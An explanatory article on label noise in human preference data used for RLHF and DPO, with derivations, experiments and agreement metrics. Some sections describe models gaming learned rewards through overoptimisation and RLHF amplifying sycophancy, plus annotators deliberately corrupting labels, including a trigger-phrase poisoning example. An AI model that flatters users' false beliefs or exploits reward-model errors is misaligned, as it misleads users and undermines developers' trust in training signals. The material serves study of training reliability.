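# Label Noise and Annotator Credibility in the Human Feedback Used to Fine-Tune Language Models

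## How human feedback is collected and how its labels go wrong

Developers build a chatbot in two broad stages. They first train a language model on an enormous body of text until it predicts the next word well. They then fine-tune it, continuing the training on a much smaller collection of material that shows what a good answer looks like. People, mostly paid contractors, produce much of this material by writing answers, marking faults in answers and choosing between answers. They are called annotators, labellers or raters.

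Some of the labels that annotators record are careless, mistaken or made up. "Label noise" usually means the differences between the recorded labels and those a careful, competent annotator would give. A developer who suspects noise can try to estimate how trustworthy each annotator is, then discard the least trustworthy labels, give them less weight, or adjust the training to allow for them. Each method has drawbacks, and choosing among them requires knowing roughly how a label gets from a contractor's screen into a model.

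### What annotators produce

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used feedback from about 40 contractors to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The same kinds of feedback are still standard.

A demonstration is an answer that an annotator writes for the model to imitate. OpenAI's demonstrations covered about 13,000 prompts. A classification label puts a response in a category. For example, OpenAI's contractors answered yes or no to questions such as whether a response followed the instruction, made something up or gave harmful advice. A preference pair is two responses to the same prompt, with a label marking the better one.

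To collect pairs faster, OpenAI had its contractors rank between four and nine responses at once. A ranking of $K$ responses yields $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so four responses give six pairs and nine give 36. But one careless ranking of nine responses can put dozens of bad pairs into the data.

The work looked much the same in 2026. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026), a report for the news site 404 Media, described OpenAI contractors who read a real user's prompt, summarise what they think the user wants, and then rate and critique several ChatGPT responses. Anthropic confirmed to the site that it also uses human review to improve its models.

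### From labels to a trained model

Annotators' errors reach the model most directly through demonstrations. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer trains the model to reproduce the answers annotators wrote, so if an answer is false, the model learns to write it too. Classification labels work the same way, except that the model learns to reproduce a category instead of an answer.

Preference pairs need a theory of how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, from 1952. It gives each response a hidden score, the reward, and makes the probability of preferring response A to response B depend only on the gap between their rewards:

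$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $r(x,A)$ is the reward of response A to that prompt, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, and a gap of 2 gives 0.88.

Nobody can observe these rewards, so the developer trains a second model, called the reward model, to estimate them. For each pair, the training minimises the loss $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the response the annotator chose and $y_l$ is the one they rejected. If the reward model scores the chosen response 2 points higher, the loss is 0.13. If the annotator had clicked the other response by mistake, the loss would be 2.13, and training would move the scores towards the mistake. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the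 developer adjusts the language model so that its answers get higher rewards, with a penalty for drifting too far from the SFT model. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to do without the separate reward model. They started from the fact that the reinforcement-learning stage has an exact solution on paper. The best model takes the old probability of each response, multiplies it by $e^{r/\beta}$, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Rearranging that solution gives the reward in terms of the model's own probabilities:

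$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The awkward part is the rescaling factor $Z(x)$, which nobody can afford to compute. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from the other's. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry formula produces the loss for direct preference optimization (DPO):

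$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{D}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\rho_\theta(y_w)}{\rho_\theta(y_l)}\right)\right], \qquad \rho_\theta(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model being trained, with parameters $\theta$, gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability under a frozen reference model, normally the SFT model. Their ratio, $\rho_\theta(y)$, is the factor by which training has made a response more or less likely. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the dataset $D$ of preference pairs.

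Each training step raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The step is larger when the model's current ranking disagrees with the label, which is sensible if the label is right. Suppose the model already favours the better response by an implied reward gap of 2. A correct label then gets a weight of 0.12, while a flipped label gets 0.88, more than seven times as much. A wrong label on an easy pair therefore has a large influence on training, at least until the model has absorbed it, but measuring the harm to the finished model requires experiments.

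### Four kinds of label noise

The Bradley–Terry model already leaves room for people to differ. With a reward gap of 1, about a quarter of labels will favour the lower-scoring response, and nobody need have made a mistake. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, separate this ordinary variation from noise by splitting annotation in two. The annotator first forms a judgement, as Bradley–Terry describes, and then something else, such as a distraction or malicious tampering, may reverse it. If $p$ is the probability that the original judgement favours A, and $\varepsilon_x$ is the chance of a reversal on that item, then

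$$P(\text{recorded label favours A}) = (1-\varepsilon_x)\,p + \varepsilon_x\,(1-p)$$

With $p = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon_x = 0.2$, the result is 0.74. At $\varepsilon_x = 0.5$, it is 0.5 for any $p$, so the label carries no information. The flip rate $\varepsilon$ of a dataset is the share of its pairs whose label favors the wrong response. The kinds of noise differ in what makes a flip more likely.

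| Kind of noise | What the chance of a wrong label depends on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Random flips | Nothing; it is equal for every label | A misclick reverses one label in fifty, whatever the text |
| Annotator-dependent errors | Who does the labelling | One rater always picks the longer answer |
| Item-dependent errors | The prompt and the responses | Raters miss a subtle slip in one of two similar proofs |
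| Deliberate corruption | What the annotator wants to achieve | A rater picks the harmful answer whenever a certain phrase appears |

Theorists often model label noise as random flips because a single number describes them. Xu and colleagues reasonably object that annotation errors surely depend partly on the content being annotated. They also depend partly on the annotator. *An Evaluation Protocol for Generative Conversational Systems* (2020) reports 54 cases in which crowd workers chose a clearly worse chatbot response, all from the same seven people.

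Item-dependent errors tend to be more common in close comparisons. In one set of simulations, *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) sets the probability of a correct label to $\sigma(m/\tau)$, where $m$ is the margin between the two things being compared and $\tau$ controls the amount of noise. The share of labels that flip rises from 12% when $m/\tau$ is 2 to 45% when it is 0.2.

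Real labels are hard to sort by cause. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, studied Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare models, and divided its doubtful votes into apathetic, adversarial and arbitrary ones. Arbitrary votes come from people doing their best on questions with no settled answer, such as how to improve the education system. Zhao and colleagues argue that these votes are not noise, because a near-even split is useful information about the two models. But an apathetic vote on such a question looks exactly like an arbitrary one, because someone who read neither answer can make the same choice as someone with unusual priorities.

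This ambiguity affects any estimate of how much noise there is. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran Cleanlab, a tool that flags suspicious labels, over five public datasets. It flagged 3.6% of HelpSteer, 39% of HH-RLHF (Anthropic's widely used set of human comparisons) and 48% of SHP, another human-labelled set. These figures are better read as the share of labels that are statistically unusual, including some that reflect honest disagreement, because a true flip rate of 48% would make SHP's labels barely better than coin tosses.

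### Why annotators get labels wrong

Haste is the obvious cause of labeling errors. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) point out in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that annotators often earn a fixed sum per example, which rewards cutting corners. Managers can also pressure annotators to hurry. Fortune (2023) quoted a worker on Google's Bard chatbot who said that an AI system flagged raters for taking their time, though Google disputed that description.

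Annotators are more tempted to skim long responses. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), de Langis, Walker and colleagues blurred the text of 1,000 preference pairs so that participants had to uncover it with the mouse as they read. People often skipped the ends of responses, and skipped more of the response they went on to reject. This may not be carelessness, since the first line can be enough to show that an answer is bad. Annotators who agreed with each other had read about as much of the text as those who disagreed. But the researchers left out the longest tenth of the items, where one would expect skimming to cause the most problems. Xu and colleagues include length among the features they use to estimate the chance that each pair's label is flipped.

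More time does not help an annotator who lacks the knowledge to judge. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which people with no time limit missed more than half of the critical errors in a model's summaries. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), annotators in this position tend to prefer longer answers and fluent but wrong ones. Both preferences carry over into trained reward models. According to *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a workshop paper, these models often give too much weight to length and to agreement with the user, and too little to factual correctness.

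Whether a label is correct also depends on the instructions given to annotators. Ouyang and colleagues asked contractors to infer what the writer of each prompt had wanted, and acknowledged that they might infer wrongly. They also changed the instructions partway through, having contractors prioritize helpfulness to the user when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness when evaluating the finished models. The same label on the same text could therefore be right under one set of instructions and wrong under the other.

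Preference labels can also depend on what annotators assume about an agent's abilities. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a long road inland. The route an annotator should prefer depends on how well they think the car drives. In the paper's human study, simple priming about an agent's abilities shifted people's preferences. The theory concerns agents that act in an environment, so applying it to chatbot answers is a guess, but few annotation guides tell people how capable to assume the model is.

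Paid work without adequate checks attracts people who have no intention of doing it. Citing an investigation by the magazine Inc., Futurism reported that spammers on a Google project run by the data company Scale AI submitted so much AI-generated junk that supervisors were advised to screen entries with a detection tool. Scale disputed the story and said it had safeguards to remove spam before delivery.

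### Annotators who hand the work to AI

Crowd workers began using chatbots soon after they became available. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, estimated that 33–46% of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, used a language model to summarise abstracts. In a follow-up experiment, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) put the share at around 30%. Asking workers not to use AI and making it harder to use, for instance by disabling copy and paste, cut the share by about half.

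*A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) describes the same short survey run on two platforms, with very different rates of suspected chatbot use. Its detection methods flagged 8% of 50 participants on Prolific, which is geared to academic research, and 83.7% of 49 on Mechanical Turk. These percentages don't transfer directly to preference labelling, because the samples are small and drawn from survey-takers, and chatbots are unusually well suited to writing text.

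Annotators who copy their answers from a language model may be harder to catch in preference labelling than in writing tasks. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* that a detector for AI-written text needs text, and a choice between A and B provides none. They accept that a copied label is sometimes more accurate than a human one. The objection is that the developer paid for human judgement and received a model's judgement instead. Annotators who consult the same model also make the same mistakes.

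*People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), published by 404 Media on September 22, is the most direct account of contractors using AI in commercial feedback work. It draws on internal documents and interviews with anonymous contractors. Of the three who did work for OpenAI, two said that people had lost their jobs for using AI. One contractor admitted using it and shared what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, which employed two of the contractors, said it removes anyone it confirms to have used AI on a task. According to one document, AI detection tools are unreliable and reviewers should avoid them. Reviewers instead look for signs such as repetitive wording and very quick completion. The article does not establish how many people were involved across OpenAI's projects, or what effect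 their labels had on any model.

A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies and was not among those said to have been dismissed, told 404 Media that they sometimes paid no attention and chose responses at random, and sometimes deliberately picked the worst response to sabotage the training.

### Credibility, confidence and thresholds

Annotator credibility, written $q$, is the estimated probability that an annotator's label matches the reference label, which is the answer the developer treats as correct. An annotator who always chooses at random between two responses has a $q$ of 0.5. One who always picks the worse response has a $q$ near 0, but once discovered does less lasting harm than the random annotator, because the developer can reverse their labels. An annotator who chooses at random half the time and picks the worse response the other half has a $q$ of about 0.25.

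Label credibility is the estimated probability that one particular label is correct. An annotator with an overall $q$ of 0.8 may be almost certain to be right about a simple arithmetic question but close to guessing about a legal one. In the notation of Xu and colleagues, a label's credibility before anyone sees its value is $1 - \varepsilon_x$.

Stated confidence, or how sure annotators say they are, can rise for reasons unrelated to accuracy. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports an experiment with 410 annotators in which seeing a language model's suggested labels made them more confident and pulled their labels towards the model's. A developer who kept only the confident answers from such a group could be selecting for the model's opinion.

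A credibility threshold is a cut-off below which the developer excludes an annotator or a label. De Langis and colleagues used two simple thresholds: they recruited only people with a platform approval rating of at least 95%, and they dropped the 1.9% of trials in which a participant had read less than a tenth of the words. Neither measures correctness directly, and approval ratings can be a very weak proxy for it, as in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, where the Mechanical Turk participants all had ratings above 98%.

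*Spot The Bot* (2020) tests the effect of filtering annotators by accuracy. Its annotators had to tell chatbots from humans in recorded conversations, so the researchers knew the right answers and could score everyone. Removing all annotators who scored below 75% left the ranking of the chatbots unchanged, even though the average score was under 75% in two of the three sets of conversations. This is reassuring about the ranking, but it also means that a strict cut-off can remove a lot of data for no visible gain. Excluding an annotator with a $q$ of 0.7 who has labelled 1,000 pairs removes about 300 wrong labels and 700 right ones.

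## What wrong labels do to a fine-tuned model

Losing 700 right labels to get rid of 300 wrong ones is worth it only if the wrong ones do enough harm. Random flips mostly make a model learn less from its data, but errors that follow a pattern can teach it something false, and more labels from the same annotators won't fix that.

### Random flips shrink reward gaps

If every label has the same chance $\varepsilon$ of a reversal, the earlier formula for the share of recorded labels that favour A simplifies to

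$$\tilde p = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,p$$

A reward model is trained only on the noisy labels, so it can only fit $\tilde p$, not the original preference $p$. Under Bradley–Terry, the reward gap that produces a probability $p$ is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. In the earlier example, flipping 20% of the labels lowered a preference of 0.9 to 0.74, which reduces the learned gap from 2.20 to 1.05. The gap between DPO's implied rewards shrinks in the same way.

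| Flip rate | Share of labels favouring A, if $p = 0.9$ | Learned reward gap | Labels needed on a close comparison, relative to clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 2.20 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.82 | 1.52 | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 0.74 | 1.05 | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 0.66 | 0.66 | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 0.58 | 0.32 | 25 times |

Subtracting one half from both sides of the formula shows why the order survives:

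$$\tilde p - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2\varepsilon)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Below a flip rate of 50%, both sides have the same sign, so most labels still favour the better response. But the majority is smaller, and a small sample can miss it. When the two responses are close in quality, finding the majority as reliably as without flips takes about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many labels, and the last column is calculated from this factor.

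Flipped labels shrink the learned reward gap most when the preference is clear. Even if everyone prefers A, flipping a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels leaves only $1-\varepsilon$ in its favour, so the learned gap cannot exceed $\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$, or 1.39 at a 20% flip rate. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a toy problem with a single pair, and the reward model's predicted preference settled at $1-\varepsilon$. The flips therefore blur the difference between bad and terrible answers. A preference of 0.999 has a true gap of 6.9, about three times the gap for 0.9, but after 20% flips its gap is only about a third larger.

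### Errors with a pattern can reverse the order

Suppose that 70% of careful annotators would prefer a short correct answer to a long mistaken one, but the actual annotators are so swayed by length that 60% of the labels on such pairs are reversed. By the formula, the share of labels favoring the correct answer is $0.6 - 0.2 \times 0.7 = 0.46$, so the reward model learns to prefer the mistaken one. If these pairs make up a fifth of the dataset and all other labels are correct, only 12% of all labels are reversed. Random flips at that rate across the whole dataset would not have changed which answer the reward model learns to prefer in any pair.

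*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses a simulation to compare random label flips with flips tied to a feature unrelated to the true preference. The simulated preferences depend on a weighted sum of features, so the researchers could measure the angle between the true weights and the learned ones. With correct labels, the angle was about 9 degrees. Random flips widened it to 22 degrees and feature-tied flips to 34 degrees, both averaged over flip rates from 10% to 40%.

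Methods built for random label errors can also fail when the errors follow a pattern. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) flipped labels in Anthropic's HH data to favour shorter responses. At flip rates of 20% and above, a loss function designed to withstand noise did worse than plain DPO.

### How much random flips cost

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, made the first systematic measurement of the damage. They needed labels whose correctness they knew, so they trained an 11-billion-parameter reward model on human preferences and treated its scores as the truth. A smaller model of 770 million parameters, already fine-tuned on good answers, wrote eight responses to each prompt, which the researchers grouped at random into four pairs. They then labelled the pairs using the large model's scores, with errors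 added in one of three ways:

- flipping each label with the same probability;
- choosing the better response with a probability that depended on the gap in scores, so that close pairs flipped more often;
- adding random noise to each score before comparing them.

The small model then trained on these labels with DPO. The two tasks were summarising Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset) and answering as a helpful assistant (part of HH). A response counted as a success if the large reward model scored it higher than the SFT model's response.

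Below a noise rate of 30%, adding ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped with 45% of the labels wrong, as the model won more than half of its comparisons, but at 50% the model did slightly worse than one with no preference training. This pattern is roughly what we would expect from the arithmetic, since the number of labels needed for a close comparison quadruples between noise rates of 40% and 45%.

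Gao and colleagues found that their three kinds of noise did similar harm at equal rates, and concluded that the rate matters but not the type. That conclusion seems too broad, because none of the three pushes labels towards a particular trait such as length, and errors that do are the ones that can reverse a ranking. They also cite estimates that 19–37% of crowd workers' preferences are wrong. If those errors were random, most real datasets would fall on the less steep part of the curve.

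The curve has held up on newer models. Wang and colleagues flipped 20% and 40% of the labels in the same two datasets, trained two models by ordinary methods, and used GPT-5 to compare the results with the SFT model's answers. They tested each reward model by using it to pick the best of 20 responses from the SFT model.

| Model | Dataset | DPO win rate at 0 / 20 / 40% added flips | Reward model win rate at 0 / 20 / 40% added flips |
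|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | HH | 85.4 / 80.4 / 69.8 | 80.0 / 78.3 / 69.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | TL;DR | 72.2 / 64.6 / 56.1 | 79.4 / 76.4 / 69.1 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | HH | 75.4 / 68.2 / 58.2 | 63.4 / 55.5 / 43.9 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | TL;DR | 73.9 / 65.4 / 54.5 | 81.3 / 76.2 / 63.3 |

In all eight cases, flipping the second 20% of labels did more harm than flipping the first 20%. The original labels also contained errors. If 30% of them were already wrong, flipping 40% at random would bring the total to 46%, close to the 50% expected from random labels. With 40% of the HH labels flipped, the answers that Qwen's reward model picked lost to the SFT model's default answers more often than they won.

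The apparent size of the harm also depends on what the researchers compare the model with. A model can lose a good deal of quality and still beat an SFT model comfortably. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* uses a stronger baseline, the same model trained with DPO on the original labels. Against that baseline, a 1.5-billion-parameter model won 45.9% of comparisons when 10% of its training labels were flipped, 41.7% at 20% and 34.5% at 30%. *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports scores on MT-Bench, a set of test conversations marked out of ten, where flipping 20% of labels lowered plain DPO's score by 0.47 points from 8.15. Converting that small-looking drop into a win rate would require running the comparison.

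### Why some studies find little harm

The most reassuring results come from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check, such as a unit test or a recorded answer to a maths problem, replaces the reward model. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3 8B to write short Python programs while deliberately reversing some of the test results. With up to 20% of the results reversed, the model's average score stayed within 1 point of the 89 out of 100 it reached with clean tests. At 30% it lost 2 points, and from 40% it dropped substantially. The 1- and 2-point differences are smaller than the uncertainty, since the 95% interval at 20% noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

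The experiment used a mild form of label noise, in which each error reversed the results of every attempt at a problem together. This exactly reverses the learning signal from that group of attempts, so with a noise rate $p$ the average signal is $1-2p$ times the clean one, the same factor as for flipped preferences. The researchers show that a common safeguard in the training algorithm, which limits the size of each update, complicates this scaling. Reversing the results of individual attempts seemed to do more harm, cutting the final score from 88.4 to 86.3 at a noise rate of 10%, though this comparison rests on few training runs.

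The researchers also drew new errors every time the model returned to a problem, so errors in one pass could cancel those in another, whereas a wrong human label stays wrong on every pass. Plesner and colleagues acknowledge that their controlled experiments don't model a checker that consistently makes the same mistakes. When they replaced the tests with the judgements of a 4-billion-parameter language model, whose mistakes presumably do follow patterns, the best score was 70, compared with 90 with real tests. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, it was 87.

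Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that training on wrong answers reduces accuracy, contrary to earlier papers claiming that models learn nearly as well from entirely wrong answers. They rechecked the dataset behind one such result and found that at least 16% of its "wrong" answers were right, either because the problem had several valid answers or because the checking software had failed to recognise the same answer in a different format. Once they removed these, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the rest was 8.5–10% less accurate on maths tests than one trained on clean data, and no better than one rewarded merely for putting its answer in a box. Low noise rates did much less damage, with 10% wrong answers reducing accuracy by 1.5%.

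Zhu and Kang also studied mistakes made by people. They took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, found errors in 372 of them and corrected these by hand. Five models with between 32 billion and 685 billion parameters scored 5.7–12.1% lower after training on the original examples than on the corrected ones. For anyone paying human annotators, this is better evidence than the artificial flips because the errors are real and a fixed part of the data, and the models are large. However, the tasks have checkable answers, and the experiments on preference flips above mostly used models of a few billion parameters or fewer. Bad labels evidently can still harm large models, but it is less clear how large chatbots respond to wrong preference labels.

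### Memorising wrong labels

A model can memorise a wrong label if it trains on it for many passes. Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, trained small language models from scratch on 40,000 four-digit additions, 5% of them with wrong answers. By about step 4,000 the model gave the correct sum on nearly all the mislabelled items, although those correct sums were not in its training data. After step 5,000 it began to produce the wrong labels, and by the end of training it had memorised almost all of them, but it still solved new additions almost perfectly.

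Du and colleagues examined the trained model's layers to see why. On mislabelled items, the middle layers still computed the correct sum, and the memorised answer replaced it only near the final layers. Memorising a few errors had therefore not erased the general skill. They expect this not to hold at higher noise rates.

In the simpler networks of *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026), memorisation did hurt performance on new data. Test accuracy peaked between the third and sixth passes through the training data, memorisation began around the tenth to twelfth, and accuracy declined as memorisation progressed. Stopping training early would seem to help such networks. It would not have helped the arithmetic models in *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), because they memorised wrong labels faster than right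 ones and learned the general rule only much later.

These networks learned from scratch, whereas a chatbot has already learned a great deal before fine-tuning starts, so the timings don't apply to it. Early stopping is still common for reward models. While building InstructGPT, OpenAI's researchers noticed that a reward model's test loss could get worse after a single pass through the training data. Early stopping is harder to apply to DPO. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) reports that the loss on held-out pairs is a poor guide to the quality of the model's answers, and that stopping when this loss was lowest selected a worse version of the model.

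Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, show that a single label on a rare comparison can mislead a reward model that trains for too long. In their example, response 1 has a true reward of 1, and responses 2 and 3 have rewards of 0. The dataset compares responses 1 and 2 a thousand times, but responses 1 and 3 only once. Under Bradley–Terry, that single label has a 27% chance of favouring response 3, even if nobody makes a mistake. With 20% of labels randomly flipped, the chance would rise to 36%. If the label does favour response 3, the loss on that pair keeps falling as the gap in favour of response 3 grows, so full training drives the gap towards infinity. A language model that then maximises the learned reward will choose response 3.

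### Optimisation enlarges the reward model's errors

Training a language model against a reward model searches for responses that score highly, including some that the reward model overrates. A harder search finds more of these. True quality typically rises at first and then falls while the measured reward keeps climbing, a pattern known as overoptimisation. This may be why using Qwen's noisy reward model to pick from 20 responses gave worse results than no selection.

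Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive an exact expression for the effect. Let $g$ be 1 if a response agrees with a user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. With $\pi$ as the ideal result of reinforcement learning, and $e^{r/\beta}$ as the multiplier for each response, as before, the change in how often the model agrees is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g] = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left(g,\, e^{r/\beta}\right)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[e^{r/\beta}\right]}$$

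The covariance on top is positive when agreeing responses tend to get larger multipliers than corrections. Suppose annotators favour agreeing answers 62% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.5, and the original model agrees in 30% of its responses. With $\beta = 1$, training raises that share to 41%. With $\beta = 0.25$, which lets the model drift further from its starting point, the share reaches 76%. The labels are the same in both cases, but the lower $\beta$ turns a mild annotator bias into a strong tendency to agree. The effect nearly vanishes if the original model almost never agrees with false beliefs, because there is little to amplify.

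The bias would remain with unlimited data, because the reward model accurately reproduces the annotators' preferences. Shapira and colleagues also show that generating several responses and keeping the highest-scoring one amplifies a bias in much the same way. Collecting fresh comparisons and retraining the reward model can reduce errors caused by too little data. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) reports that, in simulations, overoptimisation shrinks over successive rounds, although the improvement begins to level off after three.

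### When demonstrations and comparisons are both unreliable

The experiments so far corrupted one kind of feedback at a time. On a hard task, the same annotators might both write poor demonstrations and misjudge comparisons. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) simulated this by using small language models in place of annotators to train larger ones. A 2-billion-parameter model provided the feedback to train a 7-billion-parameter model to solve school maths problems and follow instructions safely, and a 70-billion-parameter model to write database queries. In a fourth setting, a 7-billion-parameter model provided the feedback to train the 70-billion-parameter model on maths.

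Each small model first learned its task from half of the correct examples. It then wrote demonstrations for the other half, making many mistakes. A second copy learned to choose between answers by training on pairs of a correct answer and a weaker one from the first copy. The small models' mistakes were systematic, as a person's would be, because they came from what the models had not learned.

SFT was fairly robust to errors in the demonstrations. In all four settings, the large model outperformed the small model that produced them. This may be because the large model already had much of the necessary skill from its original training, and even flawed demonstrations show it the task and the expected form of an answer. But it also learned some of the errors, and it performed much worse than the same model trained on correct demonstrations.

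DPO did not close that gap as intended. With unreliable comparisons, it added little or nothing to SFT and sometimes made the model worse. In the maths setting with the smaller pair of models, using only the 15% of comparisons about which the small model was most confident gave an accuracy of 35.9% after one round of DPO and 34.1% after four. Using all the comparisons gave 32% after the first round. DPO losses designed for noisy labels did little better, which is unsurprising because their theory assumes that labels are flipped at random.

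To test whether the demonstrations or the comparisons caused the problem, the researchers replaced the comparisons with correct ones. DPO then improved the model, even from the same flawed starting point, and worked best with a small $\beta$, which allows large changes. With unreliable comparisons, a small $\beta$ led to overoptimisation, and only strong regularisation kept the model from getting worse. But strong regularisation also keeps a model close to its SFT version, which had learned mistakes that only large changes could undo.

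### Repairing the demonstrations

Ye and colleagues proposed to spend the comparisons on the dataset instead. Their method, iterative label refinement, repeats these steps:

1. Split the demonstrations into two halves and fine-tune a separate model on each.
2. Have each model answer the prompts in the half it did not train on.
3. Ask the annotator to compare each new answer with the existing demonstration.
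4. Replace a demonstration when the annotator prefers the new answer, changing at most 15% of the dataset per round and starting with the choices the annotator is most confident about.
5. Fine-tune a fresh model on the updated dataset.

The split guards against memorisation, since a model trained on a wrong answer is liable to repeat it when it sees the same prompt again. Starting afresh each time also prevents the new model from inheriting the old one's mistakes, except those still in the data.

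The annotator doesn't have to be very good for this to work. Suppose 30% of the demonstrations are correct and 36% of the new answers are correct, independently of the demonstrations. Suppose also that when only one of the two is correct, the annotator picks it 60% of the time. Without the 15% limit, replacements would fix 15.1% of the dataset and spoil 7.7%, raising the share of correct demonstrations to about 37%.

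In the maths setting where DPO's performance declined, performance with label refinement rose to 38.5% after three rounds and was 37.9% after four. Label refinement also beat DPO in the other three settings. The comparisons were essential, because replacing demonstrations with model-written answers without asking anyone to compare them made performance worse on every task. The gains were modest, at a few percentage points in the smaller maths setting.

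The researchers then repeated the test with people. Online workers had one to two minutes to write each of 1,000 demonstrations, and 30 seconds to a minute for each comparison. One worker explained the machine-learning term "random forest" as a forest that does not appear on maps, and a later participant replaced this with the model's correct explanation. Over two rounds with a 70-billion-parameter model, label refinement improved the model faster than DPO did, although DPO did help somewhat this time. With strong regularisation, DPO improved the model slowly. With weak regularisation, the model improved quickly at first and then levelled off.

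The human results looked most like the simulations with unreliable demonstrations and reliable comparisons. People can evidently recognise a better answer faster than they can write one, at least on everyday questions. A time limit is a mild handicap compared with not understanding the subject, so the study does not show how well refinement works when annotators lack that understanding. Participants also chose fewer model-written answers in the second round than in the first, so later rounds may add less.

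## Measuring agreement and separating error from real disagreement

In most of the experiments above, researchers knew which labels were wrong because they had flipped them on purpose. Developers with real datasets rarely know this, so they usually give some items to two or more annotators and count how often the annotators agree. The agreement rate gives a rough idea of how noisy the labels are, but converting it into a flip rate requires assumptions that often fail, and it doesn't distinguish mistakes from differences of opinion.

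### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two annotators give the same label. Two people who never read the responses would still agree some of the time, and Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the raw agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement we would expect if both annotators kept their overall mix of labels but assigned them to items at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

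Suppose two annotators agree on 73% of preference pairs, and each picks response A half the time. By chance, both would pick A on 25% of pairs and both would pick B on another 25%. So chance agreement $p_e$ is 0.5 and kappa is $0.23/0.5 = 0.46$. On the conventional scale, which *Explanation Needs in App Reviews* (2023) reproduces, values from 0.41 to 0.60 count as moderate agreement and values from 0.61 to 0.80 as substantial.

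Kappa can mislead when one label is much more common than the other. Annotators for *SimInter* (2026) judged whether evidence supported a set of claims. With the labels simplified to two categories, one pair of annotators agreed 93.3% of the time but had a kappa of only 0.20. These figures imply chance agreement of about 92%, which happens when roughly 96% of the labels fall into one category. *Explanation Needs in App Reviews* calls this the kappa paradox and recommends always reporting raw agreement alongside kappa. Preference labels mostly avoid the problem if the better response is equally likely to be A or B. The problem is often present in harm labels because most ordinary responses are harmless.

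### Graded ratings and Krippendorff's alpha

In many projects, annotators give a score instead of making a choice. Scores of 4 and 5 are a smaller disagreement than scores of 1 and 5, so researchers often use a weighted kappa, in which the penalty grows with the square of the gap. A gap of 1 has a penalty of 1, and a gap of 4 has a penalty of 16.

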